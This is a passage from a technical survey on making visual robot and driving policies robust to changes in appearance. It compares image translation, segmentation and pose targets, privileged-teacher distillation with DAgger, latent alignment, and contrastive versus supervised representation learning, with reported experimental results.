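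Choosing the settings can now be partly automated. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a vision-language model rates how realistic the rendered images look, and an optimiser uses those ratings to adjust the simulator. The resulting policies succeeded in an average of 78.2% of real trials across six manipulation tasks. They act on images and touch without first mapping them to a predefined space, so the result is stronger evidence for randomisation than for supervised mapping.

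Several recent robots use FoundationPose, a general-purpose network that estimates an object's position and rotation, so they don't need a new detector for each object. *DexSynRefine* (2026) describes a typical pipeline. One pretrained model finds the object from a text description, another outlines it, and FoundationPose tracks it from that outline for the rest of the episode. *DemoHLM* (2025) used pose estimates from a single camera on a humanoid robot's head to run policies trained in simulation, with no further training. A pose target therefore takes little work to use today if the estimator can handle the object.

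### A standard rendering

A few coordinates can't describe a tray full of unfamiliar objects, so *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (James, Wohlhart and colleagues, 2018) uses an image as the target instead. Its method, RCAN, translates an image of any scene into the image a simulator would have produced with standard colours and lighting. A robot arm then uses the translated image to grasp objects it has never seen.

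To make training pairs, they froze the simulated scene at each time step, rendered it with random textures and lights, and rendered it again in the standard style. In the standard version, the background and tray have uniform colours, each link of the arm has its own colour, and the light is fixed. The network therefore has to redraw shadows as well as repaint surfaces. It also predicts a segmentation mask and a depth map, which serve only as extra training signals. The loss is

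λₓ · (image error) + λₘ · (mask error) + λ_d · (depth error),

where the λs are weights, plus an adversarial term. For that term, a second network learns to tell generated pictures from genuine standard renderings, and the first learns to fool it. James and colleagues added it because losses that compare pixels tend to produce blurry images. Blur is what one would expect from squared error, which favours the average of several plausible pictures.

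RCAN differs from pure supervised mapping in two ways. The graspable objects keep their random textures in the standard version so that a later system could tell them apart, which means the code isn't invariant to those textures. The grasping policy also receives the original image with the translated one, so it can react to the context.

James and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation and tested it with 102 grasps on each of several real arms. They compared RCAN with policies trained directly on randomised images.

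| Training images | Success in simulation | Real, no real training | Real, after 5,000 real grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rendering only | 99% | 21% | 30% |
| Mild randomisation | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Medium randomisation | 98% | 35% | 77% |
| Heavy randomisation | 98% | 33% | 85% |
| RCAN | 99% | 70% | 91% |

The heavy randomisation row is the closest comparison, because RCAN's translator learned from images randomised in the same way. Training a translator on these images gave twice the success rate of training the policy on them directly. James and colleagues suggest that the translator handles the visual complexity, which leaves the policy a simpler problem. A policy trained directly on randomised images has to learn both visual processing and grasping from the same reward signal.

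RCAN's advantage shrank from 37 percentage points to 6 after 5,000 real grasps, which took about a day to collect. For comparison, the same algorithm trained on 580,000 real grasps and no simulation reached 87%. So RCAN is most valuable when training on the real robot is impossible.

Fang and colleagues' ACO-MoE is a more recent method of this type.

### Road maps, depth and other intermediate maps

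A segmentation map keeps the shapes and positions of things and discards their colours. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) used the simplest version, which marks each pixel as road or not road. The driving policy learned in simulation by imitating a program with access to an exact map. It used the segmentation map to choose two points for the vehicle to drive through, and a standard controller did the steering.

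In tests, the policy drove a one-fifth-scale truck over 11 short stretches of real road. It completed 82% of the trials, or 100% when it had also been trained with data augmentation. The best policy that took colour images as input completed 27%. On three longer routes, the truck missed 4 of 23 turns on the first attempt and needed rescuing once, after it got stuck on a kerb.

Using the road map and having the policy choose points to drive through were both important. Choosing points shields the policy from differences between vehicles. In simulation, a policy that used the same map but output steering and throttle directly did poorly overall.

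*Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) compared 24 targets, including depth, surface curvature, edges and object categories. Agents learned to navigate scanned buildings by reinforcement learning, using features from frozen networks already trained to predict these targets from indoor photographs. With only four training buildings, agents that used curvature features scored 0.65 in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 0.46 for agents that learned from raw images. The score is the success rate, reduced when the agent takes a longer route than necessary. Both kinds of agent did equally well in the training buildings, but in new ones the agents trained on raw images did worse than a blind agent.

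Unfamiliar buildings differ in layout as well as appearance, so moving to them isn't a pure observation shift. The agents also take the networks' internal features as input, rather than the predicted maps. A network that predicts curvature may still encode the wallpaper in those features, so they aren't necessarily invariant to appearance even though the target is.

### Large segmentation models

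Until recently, a segmentation target required thousands of labelled images for each new setting. Segment Anything (SAM), a model trained on 11 million images, can outline almost any object from a few points or a box. *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (Wang, Ze and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM to remove the background from an agent's images. Its method, SAM-G, needs one training image with a correct mask and three hand-marked points per object. In each new image, SAM-G finds the places whose features best match those of the marked points, passes them to SAM as prompts, and blanks out everything outside the resulting mask.

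Adding SAM-G to DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, raised the average score on video_hard from 66 to 770 across eight DMControl-GB tasks. PIE-G, the strongest earlier method tested, averaged 534. On the five tasks of the earlier comparison, SAM-G averaged 852, about 100 points more than SGQN, which had the highest average in that comparison. On color_hard, SAM-G scored slightly lower than SVEA, at 737 against 793. Removing a moving background helps a great deal when the background is the main problem, but SAM-G leaves the body's own colours in the image.

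Performance depends heavily on the quality of the masks. When Wang, Ze and colleagues replaced SAM with Mask R-CNN, an older segmentation network, the average score on four tasks in video_hard fell from 830 to 87. Running a large model on every frame also slows the agent, although they used a faster version of SAM.

*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) keeps the objects separate. A detector finds objects that match short text prompts such as "robot" and "cube", and a segmentation model outlines them. SegDAC averages the image features inside each outline into one vector and passes the vectors to the policy, which can take a different number for each frame. On eight manipulation tasks, without data augmentation, SegDAC improved on earlier methods by 15% under easy visual changes, 66% under medium ones and 88% under the hardest. It trained about 1.8 times as fast as SAM-G. The outlines are a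 predefined target, but the features inside them can still change with an object's colour.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) also remove colour in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning*. They use SAM 3 to outline the robot and the object it has to handle, paint each in a fixed colour, and make everything else black. A second version replaces the object's flat colour with its estimated depth. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations. The table gives success rates in the training scene before the slash and in scenes with an unfamiliar appearance after it.

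| Task and change | Camera image | Repainted | Repainted with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, new table colours | 98.7% / 18.4% | 98.7% / 90.7% | 98.7% / 91.1% |
| Grasp a toy brick, added clutter | 98.0% / 15.0% | 96.0% / 93.3% | 96.0% / 94.0% |
| Close a microwave, new table colours | 80.7% / 9.8% | 86.7% / 83.6% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

All the policies for a task had the same architecture and demonstrations, so the input accounts for the difference. Depth helped noticeably on the microwave task but hardly at all on the other two. Using a fixed colour matters too. When Ding and colleagues blanked out the background but left the robot and object in their original colours, the success rate with recoloured objects was 75.5% on the lifting task and 12.7% on the microwave task. With repainting, the rates were 89.5% and 85.3%.

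These tests cover colours, backgrounds and clutter, but none of them moves the camera. A segmentation map drawn from the camera's angle changes when the camera moves, so it depends on the state alone only if the camera is fixed. Object coordinates measured relative to the table stay the same when the camera moves.

### Targets that leave something out

If T(s) contains only the cart's position and omits the colour of the lamp above the track, the policy can't tell which end gives the reward, however accurate the mapping is. Colour distortion causes the same problem. An engineer who notices the omission can add the lamp's colour to the target. Repainting the lamp in a fixed colour, as Ding and colleagues do with objects, would remove the information the policy needs.

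The robot is easy to forget when listing the relevant objects. Painting only the object and leaving the robot out reduced success from 98.7% to 7.3% on the lifting task and from 74.7% to 5.3% on a task that involved closing a grill. The painted images showed what to grasp, but not where the robot's gripper was.

The road map in Müller and colleagues' experiments has no traffic lights, signs, lane markings, other vehicles or pedestrians. They collected their demonstrations on empty simulated streets, so the omission didn't affect their results, but the policy couldn't drive safely in traffic. They suggest adding the missing categories to the map or giving them to the policy separately.

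A target that works well for one task may not suit another. In the navigation study, object categories gave the best features for finding a wooden crate, and distance gave the best features for exploring, presumably because an explorer has to recognise open space. Neither did especially well on the other task. The rankings of the 24 targets were almost uncorrelated across three tasks, even though all three tasks involved moving around indoors.

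*Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* proposes using several targets together, chosen to cover as many of the others as possible. On reaching a given location, a set of four scored 0.749, the best single target for that task scored 0.76, and the best single target chosen without knowing the task scored 0.58. A broader set is less likely to omit a feature the task needs, but it also includes more features that could change with the context.

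RCAN takes the same remedy further by giving the policy the original image as well. The policy can then recover anything the target leaves out, but nothing forces it to ignore the image's irrelevant details.

### Labels that exist only in simulation

A simulator provides perfect labels, but its images don't look quite real, so a network trained on them can do worse on real photographs. Müller and colleagues trained a segmentation network in simulation to produce road maps. They scored it by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The network scored 97.5% in simulation and 56.7% on real photographs. They hadn't randomised the textures because their simulator didn't support it.

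They avoided the problem by reversing the direction of transfer. For both training and deployment, they used a network trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street photographs from dozens of cities. It scored 87.4% on their real images and 92.2% on simulated ones. This approach relies on someone having already labelled thousands of street photographs, so it wouldn't work for a new factory part.

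Large pretrained models reduce the work of labeling real images. For two tasks on a real robot arm, Ding and colleagues used SAM 3 to outline the robot and the target in 20 demonstrations per training run, and a person corrected wrong outlines with a click. They then adapted SAM 3 to those outlines. In the task of touching a marked spot, the resulting policy succeeded in 88.3% of trials on the usual surface and in 83.3% and 81.7% on two unfamiliar ones. A policy trained on camera images succeeded in 61.7%, 21.7% and 25.0% of trials on the same three surfaces.

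Some labels are hard to obtain outside a simulator. In *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), a grasping policy learns in simulation from the exact state of the object, which the real robot can't measure. A second policy then learns to imitate the first from depth images and joint readings, under random camera poses and sensor noise. Its labels are the first policy's actions, so the robot doesn't have to estimate the object's full state. With one of the two robot hands tested, the second policy grasped the object and delivered it to a basket in 17 of 25 real trials.

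### Confident errors outside the training range

A mapping trained with squared error outputs a position for every image, even one unlike any in its training data, and nothing in the output indicates that the image is unfamiliar. Suppose the cart's mapping was trained without images of the beach, and it outputs 2 when the cart is at position 4. The policy then pushes right, against the end of the track. The cart doesn't move, so the next image is the same and the mapping makes the same error. The cart stays there and gets a return of 0 instead of 9. Errors of the same size that varied randomly from step to step would have let it escape.

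Pretrained models can fail like this too. On one of Ding and colleagues' simulated tasks, SAM 3 did not find the gripper even in the training scene, and its overlap with the true outline was 0.0%. After they adapted the model with outlines from the training scene alone, the overlap rose to about 99%, even with table colours it hadn't seen. The repair was easy because the simulator supplied correct outlines and they had checked the model's output.

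Small translation errors can also do damage if they affect parts of the image the policy relies on. RCAN's translated images sometimes contained artefacts near the gripper, where the held objects are small. Such artefacts would barely change the average error over all pixels, but the policy often couldn't distinguish an empty closed gripper from one holding an object, so it rarely opened the gripper to try again. The same algorithm readily regrasped when trained on real images. Regrasping returned after 5,000 real grasps, probably because the policy learned to use the original image.

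Some targets are ambiguous. A bottle looks the same at any rotation about its axis, so FoundationPose's estimate of that angle can keep changing while the bottle stands still. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) excluded such objects from its real-world tests for this reason. Another solution would be to leave the angle out of the target, since it doesn't affect the grasp of a perfectly symmetrical object. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) found that adjusting a robot's movements directly from FoundationPose's estimates could be brittle in contact-heavy tasks, where a learned policy succeeded.

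Most remedies aim to make the policy tolerate errors. *DemoHLM* replaces frame-by-frame estimates with a tracker built for fast motion, because the robot's own movement made objects jitter in the image. *AdaDexTrack* adds a module that makes small corrections to the hand's targets while it moves, before errors can build up. On real objects, the system performed better with the module than without it.

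Müller and colleagues trained their driving policy in simulation on the segmentation network's output, although perfect maps were available. The policy could then learn to cope with errors such as ragged edges and missing patches of road. This works as long as the network makes similar mistakes in simulation and the real world, and they report that the network's accuracy dropped in complex lighting and unusual situations.

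## Can a trained policy's own features serve as the target?

The internal features of a policy that already solves the task can replace a hand-written target. They must contain everything needed for the task, while an engineer writing a target by hand can forget something, such as the lamp or the gripper.

1. Train a teacher where learning is easy, either on the simulator's true state or on images of one clean scene, and then freeze it.
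2. Render the same states in many contexts. For each state, record the teacher's features or the action it would take.
3. Train a student network to produce those features or actions from the shifted images.

A student that learns features passes them to the teacher's final layers, which choose the action, while a student that learns actions is a complete policy by itself. Both are supervised mapping, and the feature version has the same squared-error loss and the same kind of error bound as before. SODA also uses the code of a plain image as its target, but that code keeps changing while the agent learns.

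### What the teacher's features keep

The teacher computes its actions from its features, so the features must contain everything its policy uses. Suppose the teacher receives the cart's position and the colour of the lamp above the track. The correct push from position 2 depends on that colour, so the teacher's features must contain it, and the student has to extract it from the image. If the engineer forgets to give the teacher the colour, the teacher earns poor returns, which reveals the mistake before anyone trains a student.

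The student's target for a given cart position is the same for every background, because the teacher never receives the changed background. When the student receives an image of the cart in front of bricks, its target is the teacher's code for the same position in front of the grey wall. A teacher trained on clean images might encode that wall, but this does no harm because the wall is the same in every target.

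Features can still include details that don't affect the policy's actions, since nothing forces a network to discard them at an early layer. Using actions as the target leaves these details out. In the original cart task, positions 1 and 2 require the same push, so a student trained only on actions may represent both positions the same way.

Target features reflect the task only if the network that produces them was trained on it. *UniLatent* (2026) trains an encoder for one robot's images to match a frozen DINOv2's features for paired images of another robot. A policy trained on the first robot's demonstrations can then run on the second. But DINOv2 learned from photographs, so its features reflect what distinguishes photographs rather than what the robot's task requires.

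### DAgger

Behaviour cloning trains a student to copy the teacher's actions on the teacher's own trajectories. One mistake can take the student to a situation the teacher never visited, where the student has no training and makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the resulting loss. If the student errs with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the student's total loss over an episode of T steps can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the excess can reach 10, equal to the maximum loss over 10 steps.

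Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects labels where the student goes.

1. Let the teacher act, and store each observation with the teacher's action.
2. Train the student on the stored data.
3. Let the student act, and ask the teacher what it would have done in each situation the student reaches.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train the student again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the student that does best on validation data.

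If the student errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the teacher's remaining cost. A wrong push delays the cart by at most two steps, so u = 2, and the bound is 0.2 instead of 10 for the same T and ε. The number of rounds DAgger needs to find such a student is roughly proportional to uT, and how small ε can get depends on how well any single student can fit all the collected data. Labelling every frame would tire a human teacher, but a network that reads the simulator's state can do it with very little computation.

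### Learning to drive from a teacher that cheats

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, applied this to driving in a simulated city. Their teacher saw an exact map of the surrounding 64×64 metres, with the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It learned to output points for the car to drive through from about four hours of driving by the simulator's built-in autopilot. The student saw only the car's speed and the image from a forward-facing camera, and learned to output the same points as the teacher.

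At every moment, the teacher also gave a separate set of points for each of four commands, such as "turn left" and "go straight", including those it was not following. The student could learn from all four at once. The table gives the share of routes completed in an unfamiliar town, without traffic and under unfamiliar weather.

| How the camera-based student learned | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Directly from the autopilot | 20% |
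| From the teacher, on recorded routes, one command at a time | 16% |
| The same, with the student driving (as in DAgger) | 64% |
| On recorded routes, with all four commands | 96% |
| With the student driving and all four commands | 100% |

The gain came from labels that recorded driving can't supply. Putting a teacher between the autopilot and the student didn't help by itself. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly concludes from this line of work that supervision design matters as much as network architecture.

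A second benchmark, which counts serious collisions as failures, comes close to isolating observation shift. The student trained in four kinds of weather and was then tested in two new ones. The teacher never sees the weather. These are success rates in the unfamiliar town, using the newer of two simulator versions.

| Traffic | Teacher, familiar weather | Teacher, new weather | Student, familiar weather | Student, new weather |
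|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Regular | 95% | 93% | 94% | 62% |
| Dense | 46% | 45% | 51% | 39% |

Under familiar weather, the student drove about as well as its teacher. New weather hardly affected the teacher but lowered the student's score by 30 points on empty streets, so the student's features were not invariant to weather it hadn't seen. In the older version, which had different graphics, the student lost at most 4 points. A good teacher gives the student good targets, but only for the images in the training data.

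Chen and colleagues also tried training one network to predict the map from the camera image and a second to drive using the predicted map. This pair completed 62% of the routes in the first benchmark's test, while the student completed 100%. The predicted maps were good on recorded data but went wrong on slightly unfamiliar images. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the map network never trained on situations that its own driving produced. But a student with the same limitation, trained only on recorded routes, still reached 96%. Predicting a few points on the road is probably easier than predicting a map of the whole street, most of which doesn't affect the next turn.

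*VIRAL* (2025) applies the same approach to a humanoid robot. A teacher learns by reinforcement learning from the simulator's full state, which avoids the computation needed to render images. A student then learns the teacher's actions from colour images and joint readings, using a mixture of DAgger and behaviour cloning. *VIRAL* randomises materials, lighting, camera position and sensor delays while the student trains. Without further training, the student can control a real Unitree G1 robot as it walks, grasps objects, carries them and puts them down. The invariance comes from the randomised images, as it did for Tobin and colleagues' detectors.

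### Matching features without pairs

A student needs images paired with the teacher's output for the same state, and a robot that arrives in a new kitchen has no such pairs. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces ILA, which matches the overall distribution of features instead. ILA keeps the policy's final layers frozen and adjusts the encoder after deployment, without rewards.

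1. In the training scene, act at random and store the encoder's codes and the actions.
2. Train one small network to predict the next code from the current code and action, and another to predict the action from two successive codes.
3. Act at random in the new scene.
4. Train a discriminator to tell the new codes from the stored ones. Adjust the encoder to fool it and to keep both predictions accurate.

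Matching distributions does not determine which code belongs to which position. A cart that moves at random spends equal time at all four positions, so an encoder that swapped the codes of positions 1 and 4 would produce the right distribution but the wrong actions. All 24 ways of assigning the four codes to the four positions give the same distribution, so the discriminator cannot distinguish them. The predictions in step 2 can rule out the wrong assignments, because under them a push to the right no longer has the expected effect.

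Yoneda and colleagues tested ILA on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with one strong, fixed distraction at a time. They used a DrQ-v2 agent trained without distractions.

| Change | No adaptation | ILA | ILA without predictions | ILA without discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
| Camera pose | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

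Adding the predictions made almost no difference, so the ambiguity seems to matter less in practice than in the toy example. One likely reason is that the encoder starts from its trained weights, which already give many images roughly the right codes. Using the predictions alone hurt performance, which Yoneda and colleagues attribute to codes that were too far from those the prediction networks were trained on. ILA helped much less with camera changes than with changes to backgrounds or colours.

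They also trained a policy in simulation to move a robot arm to a red disc, then ran it on a real arm. Before adaptation, the policy succeeded in 15% of trials and kept moving the gripper to the edge of the table wherever the disc was. After adaptation, it succeeded in about 90% of 20 trials. Random movement covered the useful states in these tasks, but it wouldn't in a task where the robot can reach the important states only through skilled behaviour. Performance also didn't rise steadily during adaptation, and without rewards there is no obvious way to tell when to stop.

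### Joining an encoder to a policy trained elsewhere

Two agents trained separately usually have incompatible codes, even for the same task. Relative representations avoid this by describing each image by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference images, called anchors. These similarities are the same for two encoders whose codes differ only by a rotation, so a policy trained on them can work with either encoder. Because the anchors' codes shift as the encoder learns, *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) uses a moving average of them. In a car-racing game, an encoder trained on green grass and a policy trained on red grass scored 787 together with R3L and 167 without it. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the most recent account, still credits the moving average with making the method work during reinforcement learning. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement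 Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, SAPS, which needs no special training. It fits an affine map (a matrix and an offset) from one finished encoder's codes to another's. SAPS scored 786 on the same combination, and 764 with a policy that had learned to drive slowly, where R3L scored 268. It did much worse on a moon-landing game, apparently because a small error in the code is enough to crash the lander. Under normal gravity, its agents scored between 8 and 52, while agents whose encoder and policy were trained together scored about 200.

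Both methods need anchors that show the same states in both scenes. Ricciardi and colleagues get them by recolouring the images or by replaying the same actions from the same random seed. Replaying works only if the game is deterministic.

### A teacher that sees only rewards

All these methods assume some correspondence between the old observations and the new ones. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by using a teacher whose only input is the history of its rewards and actions. If the states, dynamics and rewards stay the same, changing the observations cannot affect the teacher.

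The approach works when the reward changes smoothly with the state. If the reward rises as the agent nears a goal, the agent can infer its position from how the reward changes over several moves. The toy cart's reward is much less helpful. After a run of zeros, the agent can't infer whether position 3 is to its left or right, so it has to push one way to find out.

Byrd and colleagues gave the teacher a recurrent network and trained it by reinforcement learning, with an extra loss that pulled its actions towards those of an expert with normal observations. The teacher reached 95% of the score of a state-based policy at moving a point to a target, 66% at balancing a pole and 70% at car racing. They then changed the racing game from a flat view from above to a three-dimensional camera view. The teacher could drive in the new game without retraining, so they used it to train a student on the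 new images with DAgger. The student was close to optimal after 70,000 steps, far sooner than an agent that learned from the images without a teacher. After training, the student no longer needs the reward.

They also compared this with supervised mapping to the true state. One network learned to estimate the state and another the reward, both from 100,000 images of the pole-balancing task. The state-based policy scored 189 on estimated states, no better than the 193 scored by random actions. The reward-based policy scored 736 on estimated rewards. The reward is easier to estimate because it is one number and the state is five, but part of the gap may come from velocity, which is part of the state but isn't visible in a single image.

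The method still needs a reward in the new environment. In the racing game, the reward depends on the car's distance from the next waypoint and its angle to the track, so computing it requires the car's position, which is privileged information. The teacher also gets worse as the state gains dimensions. With a fixed length of history, it earned 99% of the best possible reward when the point moved in one dimension and 57% when it moved in six. All the experiments were in simulation, including a test in which the racing policy steered a simulated robot through scans of two real buildings.

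### When the teacher knows too much

The main objection to privileged teachers is that a student can't copy decisions based on information it doesn't have. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best imitation averages the teacher's actions over the states that look the same to the student. When the mirrored camera makes positions 1 and 4 look alike but the teacher pushes right in one and left in the other, the student learns to push each way half the time.

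Copying the teacher's average behavior can be worse than ignoring the teacher. One of their examples has four doors. The first opens with a long, fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one chosen at random gives 2 and the others give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The student sees the teacher open each of the three equally often, copies that, and earns −2/3 on average. Because the student can't tell which door gives 2, its best policy is to enter the code, which the teacher never demonstrates.

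DAgger doesn't solve this, because its labels come from the same teacher. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, built four tasks in which the teacher sees more than the student. In the tunnel task, the teacher sees every square around it, while the student sees only the three in front and has to turn to look for obstacles. The teacher doesn't need to turn to look, so it never demonstrates this to the student. In the corner task, only the teacher knows which corner of a grid is the goal. The table gives the student's return for the cheetah task and its success rate for the others.

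| Method | Corner | Tunnel | Collecting boxes | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teachers, all the imitation methods matched or approached the teachers' scores, so the missing information explains the failures.

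How much this matters for observation shift depends on the block assumption. If every image determines its state, the student can in principle work out whatever the teacher knows, so there is no gap. Mammadov and colleagues point out that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the teacher's action depends only on what the student's observation reveals. This condition still holds under a new background or colour, but may fail if the camera angle hides the object behind the gripper. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that imitating an expert can fail when the expert acts differently in states the student cannot tell apart, and gives a condition under which imitation is efficient.

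One response is to imitate selectively. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary policy to copy the teacher from the student's observations. The student mostly imitates the teacher where this copy is accurate and mostly learns from reward elsewhere. In the four-door case, the student is then free to discover the code.

Other methods change the teacher. SITT trains teacher and student together and penalises the teacher for behaviour the student can't match. This improved the student on the tunnel task, but the teacher's score on the cheetah task fell from 2,187 to 963. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher trained with extra motor noise can be better to copy, even when the real task has no such noise. They also found that the choice between copying a privileged teacher and using plain reinforcement learning depends on how random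 the underlying dynamics are.

RAIL goes further and stops the teacher from using private information at all. It uses InfoNCE to train one encoder for the teacher's observations and another for the student's, with the two observations of the same moment as the positive pair. The teacher's policy learns by reinforcement learning on the resulting code, and the student runs the same policy on its own encoder's output. Gradients from the reward must not reach the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let them through, the student's success on the tunnel task fell from 100% to 18%, because the teacher's code began to include information only the teacher could see. With the gradients blocked, a separate network could predict the agent's position perfectly from the teacher's code, but it predicted the goal corner correctly only 25.4% of the time, which is about chance.

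RAIL is thus a contrastive method, but it pairs an image with a list of state variables, whereas CURL pairs two crops of one image. This matters for observation shift because two crops share the background, while an image and the list share only what the list contains. RAIL's loss therefore doesn't reward the encoder for recording the background, and nobody has to design an augmentation that changes it. The engineer still has to write the list and collect both kinds of observation at the same moment.

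## How do contrastive learning and supervised mapping compare?

In contrastive learning, the engineer specifies what doesn't matter by varying it within positive pairs, whereas in supervised mapping the engineer specifies what does matter by including it in the target. If the pairs never vary the background, it may therefore stay in the representation, while a relevant object that the target omits, such as a lamp, can't enter it. Task-driven methods use rewards, dynamics or good actions instead, but someone still has to supply them.

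| | Contrastive learning | Task-driven methods | Supervised mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer specifies | Which images form a positive pair | A reward, or a source of good actions | The target space |
| Data and labels | Unlabelled images, edited or taken from several cameras | Experience with rewards or good actions | Images with a target value for each |
| What prevents collapse | Negatives, or a slowly updated copy of the network | Having to predict rewards that vary | Targets that differ between states |
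| Information lost | Whatever varies within pairs, and sometimes features that easier ones crowd out | Whatever has not affected rewards or good actions so far | Whatever the target omits |
| How failure shows itself | Low returns, while the loss may stay low | Low returns, or codes that become alike when rewards are rare | Error on labelled test images, but omissions show only in returns |
| When the task changes | The encoder can stay if the pairs still suit the task | The encoder usually needs retraining | The mapping can stay if the target covers the new task |

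Moving the cart's reward from position 3 to position 1 illustrates the last row. A mapping to position and a contrastive code trained on repainted backgrounds both still work because they record position, so only the policy has to change. A code that records only the best action for the old reward fails because it doesn't distinguish positions 1 and 2, which now require different actions.

Regression error has units, such as centimetres or degrees, so it is useful for diagnosis even in a contrastive agent. Srinivas and colleagues used it to check whether CURL's images contained enough information about the state, which they couldn't have determined from the value of the contrastive loss.

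### Same images, different targets

Contrastive learning and supervised mapping need nearly the same data if a simulator can re-render a stored state. Two renderings of one state form a positive pair, and the simulator's record of that state labels both. Robot simulators such as the one in *Isaac Lab* (2025) already supply states and matching images for training students from privileged teachers. With such a simulator, the main choice left is between the relative targets of contrastive learning and the absolute targets of supervised mapping.

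A relative target constrains how codes are arranged with respect to one another, with the same state close together and different states apart. An absolute target fixes each code. CURL's loss is relative, and it can't distinguish between encoders that differ by an invertible matrix A. If every code z becomes Az, and the matrix W in the score becomes A⁻ᵀWA⁻¹, then

(Aq)ᵀ (A⁻ᵀWA⁻¹) (Ak) = qᵀWk.

Suppose the cart's code has four numbers, one for each position, with a 1 for the current position and 0 for the rest. Swapping the codes for positions 1 and 4 leaves every score, and therefore the contrastive loss, unchanged, but a policy trained before the swap would push the wrong way at both ends of the track. Regression onto the position number allows only one arrangement because each position has a fixed target.

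With an absolute target, one team can therefore train the policy while another trains the mapping, and a new camera requires only a new mapping. With a relative target, the policy has to learn from one particular encoder's codes, unless someone uses shared reference images to translate between encoders, as R3L and SAPS do. But relative targets require less information about the scene. For example, two synchronised cameras in a kitchen supply positive pairs without anyone measuring where the objects are. Relative targets also suit things with no obvious coordinates, such as a crumpled towel.

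Acar, Binici and colleagues (2023), in *Visual-Policy Learning through Multi-Camera View to Single-Camera View Knowledge Distillation*, tried both kinds of target with a simulated robot arm. Their teacher used a camera on the gripper and one or two fixed cameras. The student had a single camera, whose position changed at random in every episode, and it learned to copy the teacher's actions. To train the student's encoder, they compared two losses:

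- The absolute loss lowers the distance between the student's features and the teacher's features for the same moment.
- The relative loss compares every pair of observations in a batch, and trains the student's features to have the same cosine similarities as the teacher's.

The absolute loss worked better than the relative loss, but the evidence is limited. The comparison covered one task, lifting a cube, and the relative loss wasn't InfoNCE. Both losses also took their targets from a trained policy's features, so the experiment didn't test physical coordinates as targets.

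With the absolute loss, the student of the three-camera teacher lifted the cube in 96.0% of trials and a mug in 81.7% from random camera angles. The teacher's success rates were lower, at 68.7% and 41.3%, because it had trained only from fixed angles. An agent with one randomly placed camera and no teacher never succeeded at either task. On a real arm, the student lifted the cube in 50% to 80% of trials, depending on the camera angle.

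A contrastive loss can also have an absolute target. *Learning Adaptive Cross-Embodiment Visuomotor Policy with Contrastive Prompt Orchestration* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPO, a navigation method that processes images with a frozen vision-language model, CLIP. CAPO learns a separate set of extra input vectors for each factor on the engineer's list, which includes brightness, hue and field of view. For lighting, InfoNCE pairs an image with a relit copy, and a squared-error term pulls their codes together. Those targets are relative, but another InfoNCE loss matches images to CLIP's fixed codes for short descriptions of the goal object. These text codes work like labels, although the loss still uses negatives.

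### Adding supervised losses to contrastive ones

*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, by Yang, Finn and Sadigh, comes closest to directly testing the two kinds of loss, though it studies imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. The robots learned each task, such as putting a pen in a cup, from 200 demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm.

The encoder also trained on images of motionless scenes, with each scene showing a single state from several angles, under different lights or with different clutter. These images are easy to make because the simulator doesn't have to model movement. In two simulators, the team froze 1,000 states per task and rendered each from ten viewpoints. They also filmed 50 real scenes, taking about 200 images of each.

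Two images form a positive pair if they show the same frozen scene or come from almost the same moment of one demonstration. All other pairs are negatives, including images with the same camera and lighting but different states. Half of each batch comes from a single task, because otherwise the encoder could separate many negatives by identifying their dataset, and training would push it less to distinguish small differences in state. The loss is the contrastive loss with a fixed minimum separation described earlier, not InfoNCE.

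The supervised part consists of two regression losses. For codes z₁ and z₂ of the same state from two cameras, the camera-pose loss is

L_pose = ‖ g(z₁) − g(z₂) − T ‖²,

where g is a small network and T is the position and rotation of one camera relative to the other, with distances rescaled. The bounding-box loss is

L_box = ‖ h(z) − b ‖²,

where h is another small network and b gives the positions of the important objects within the image. Training minimises a weighted sum of these two losses, the contrastive loss and the imitation loss.

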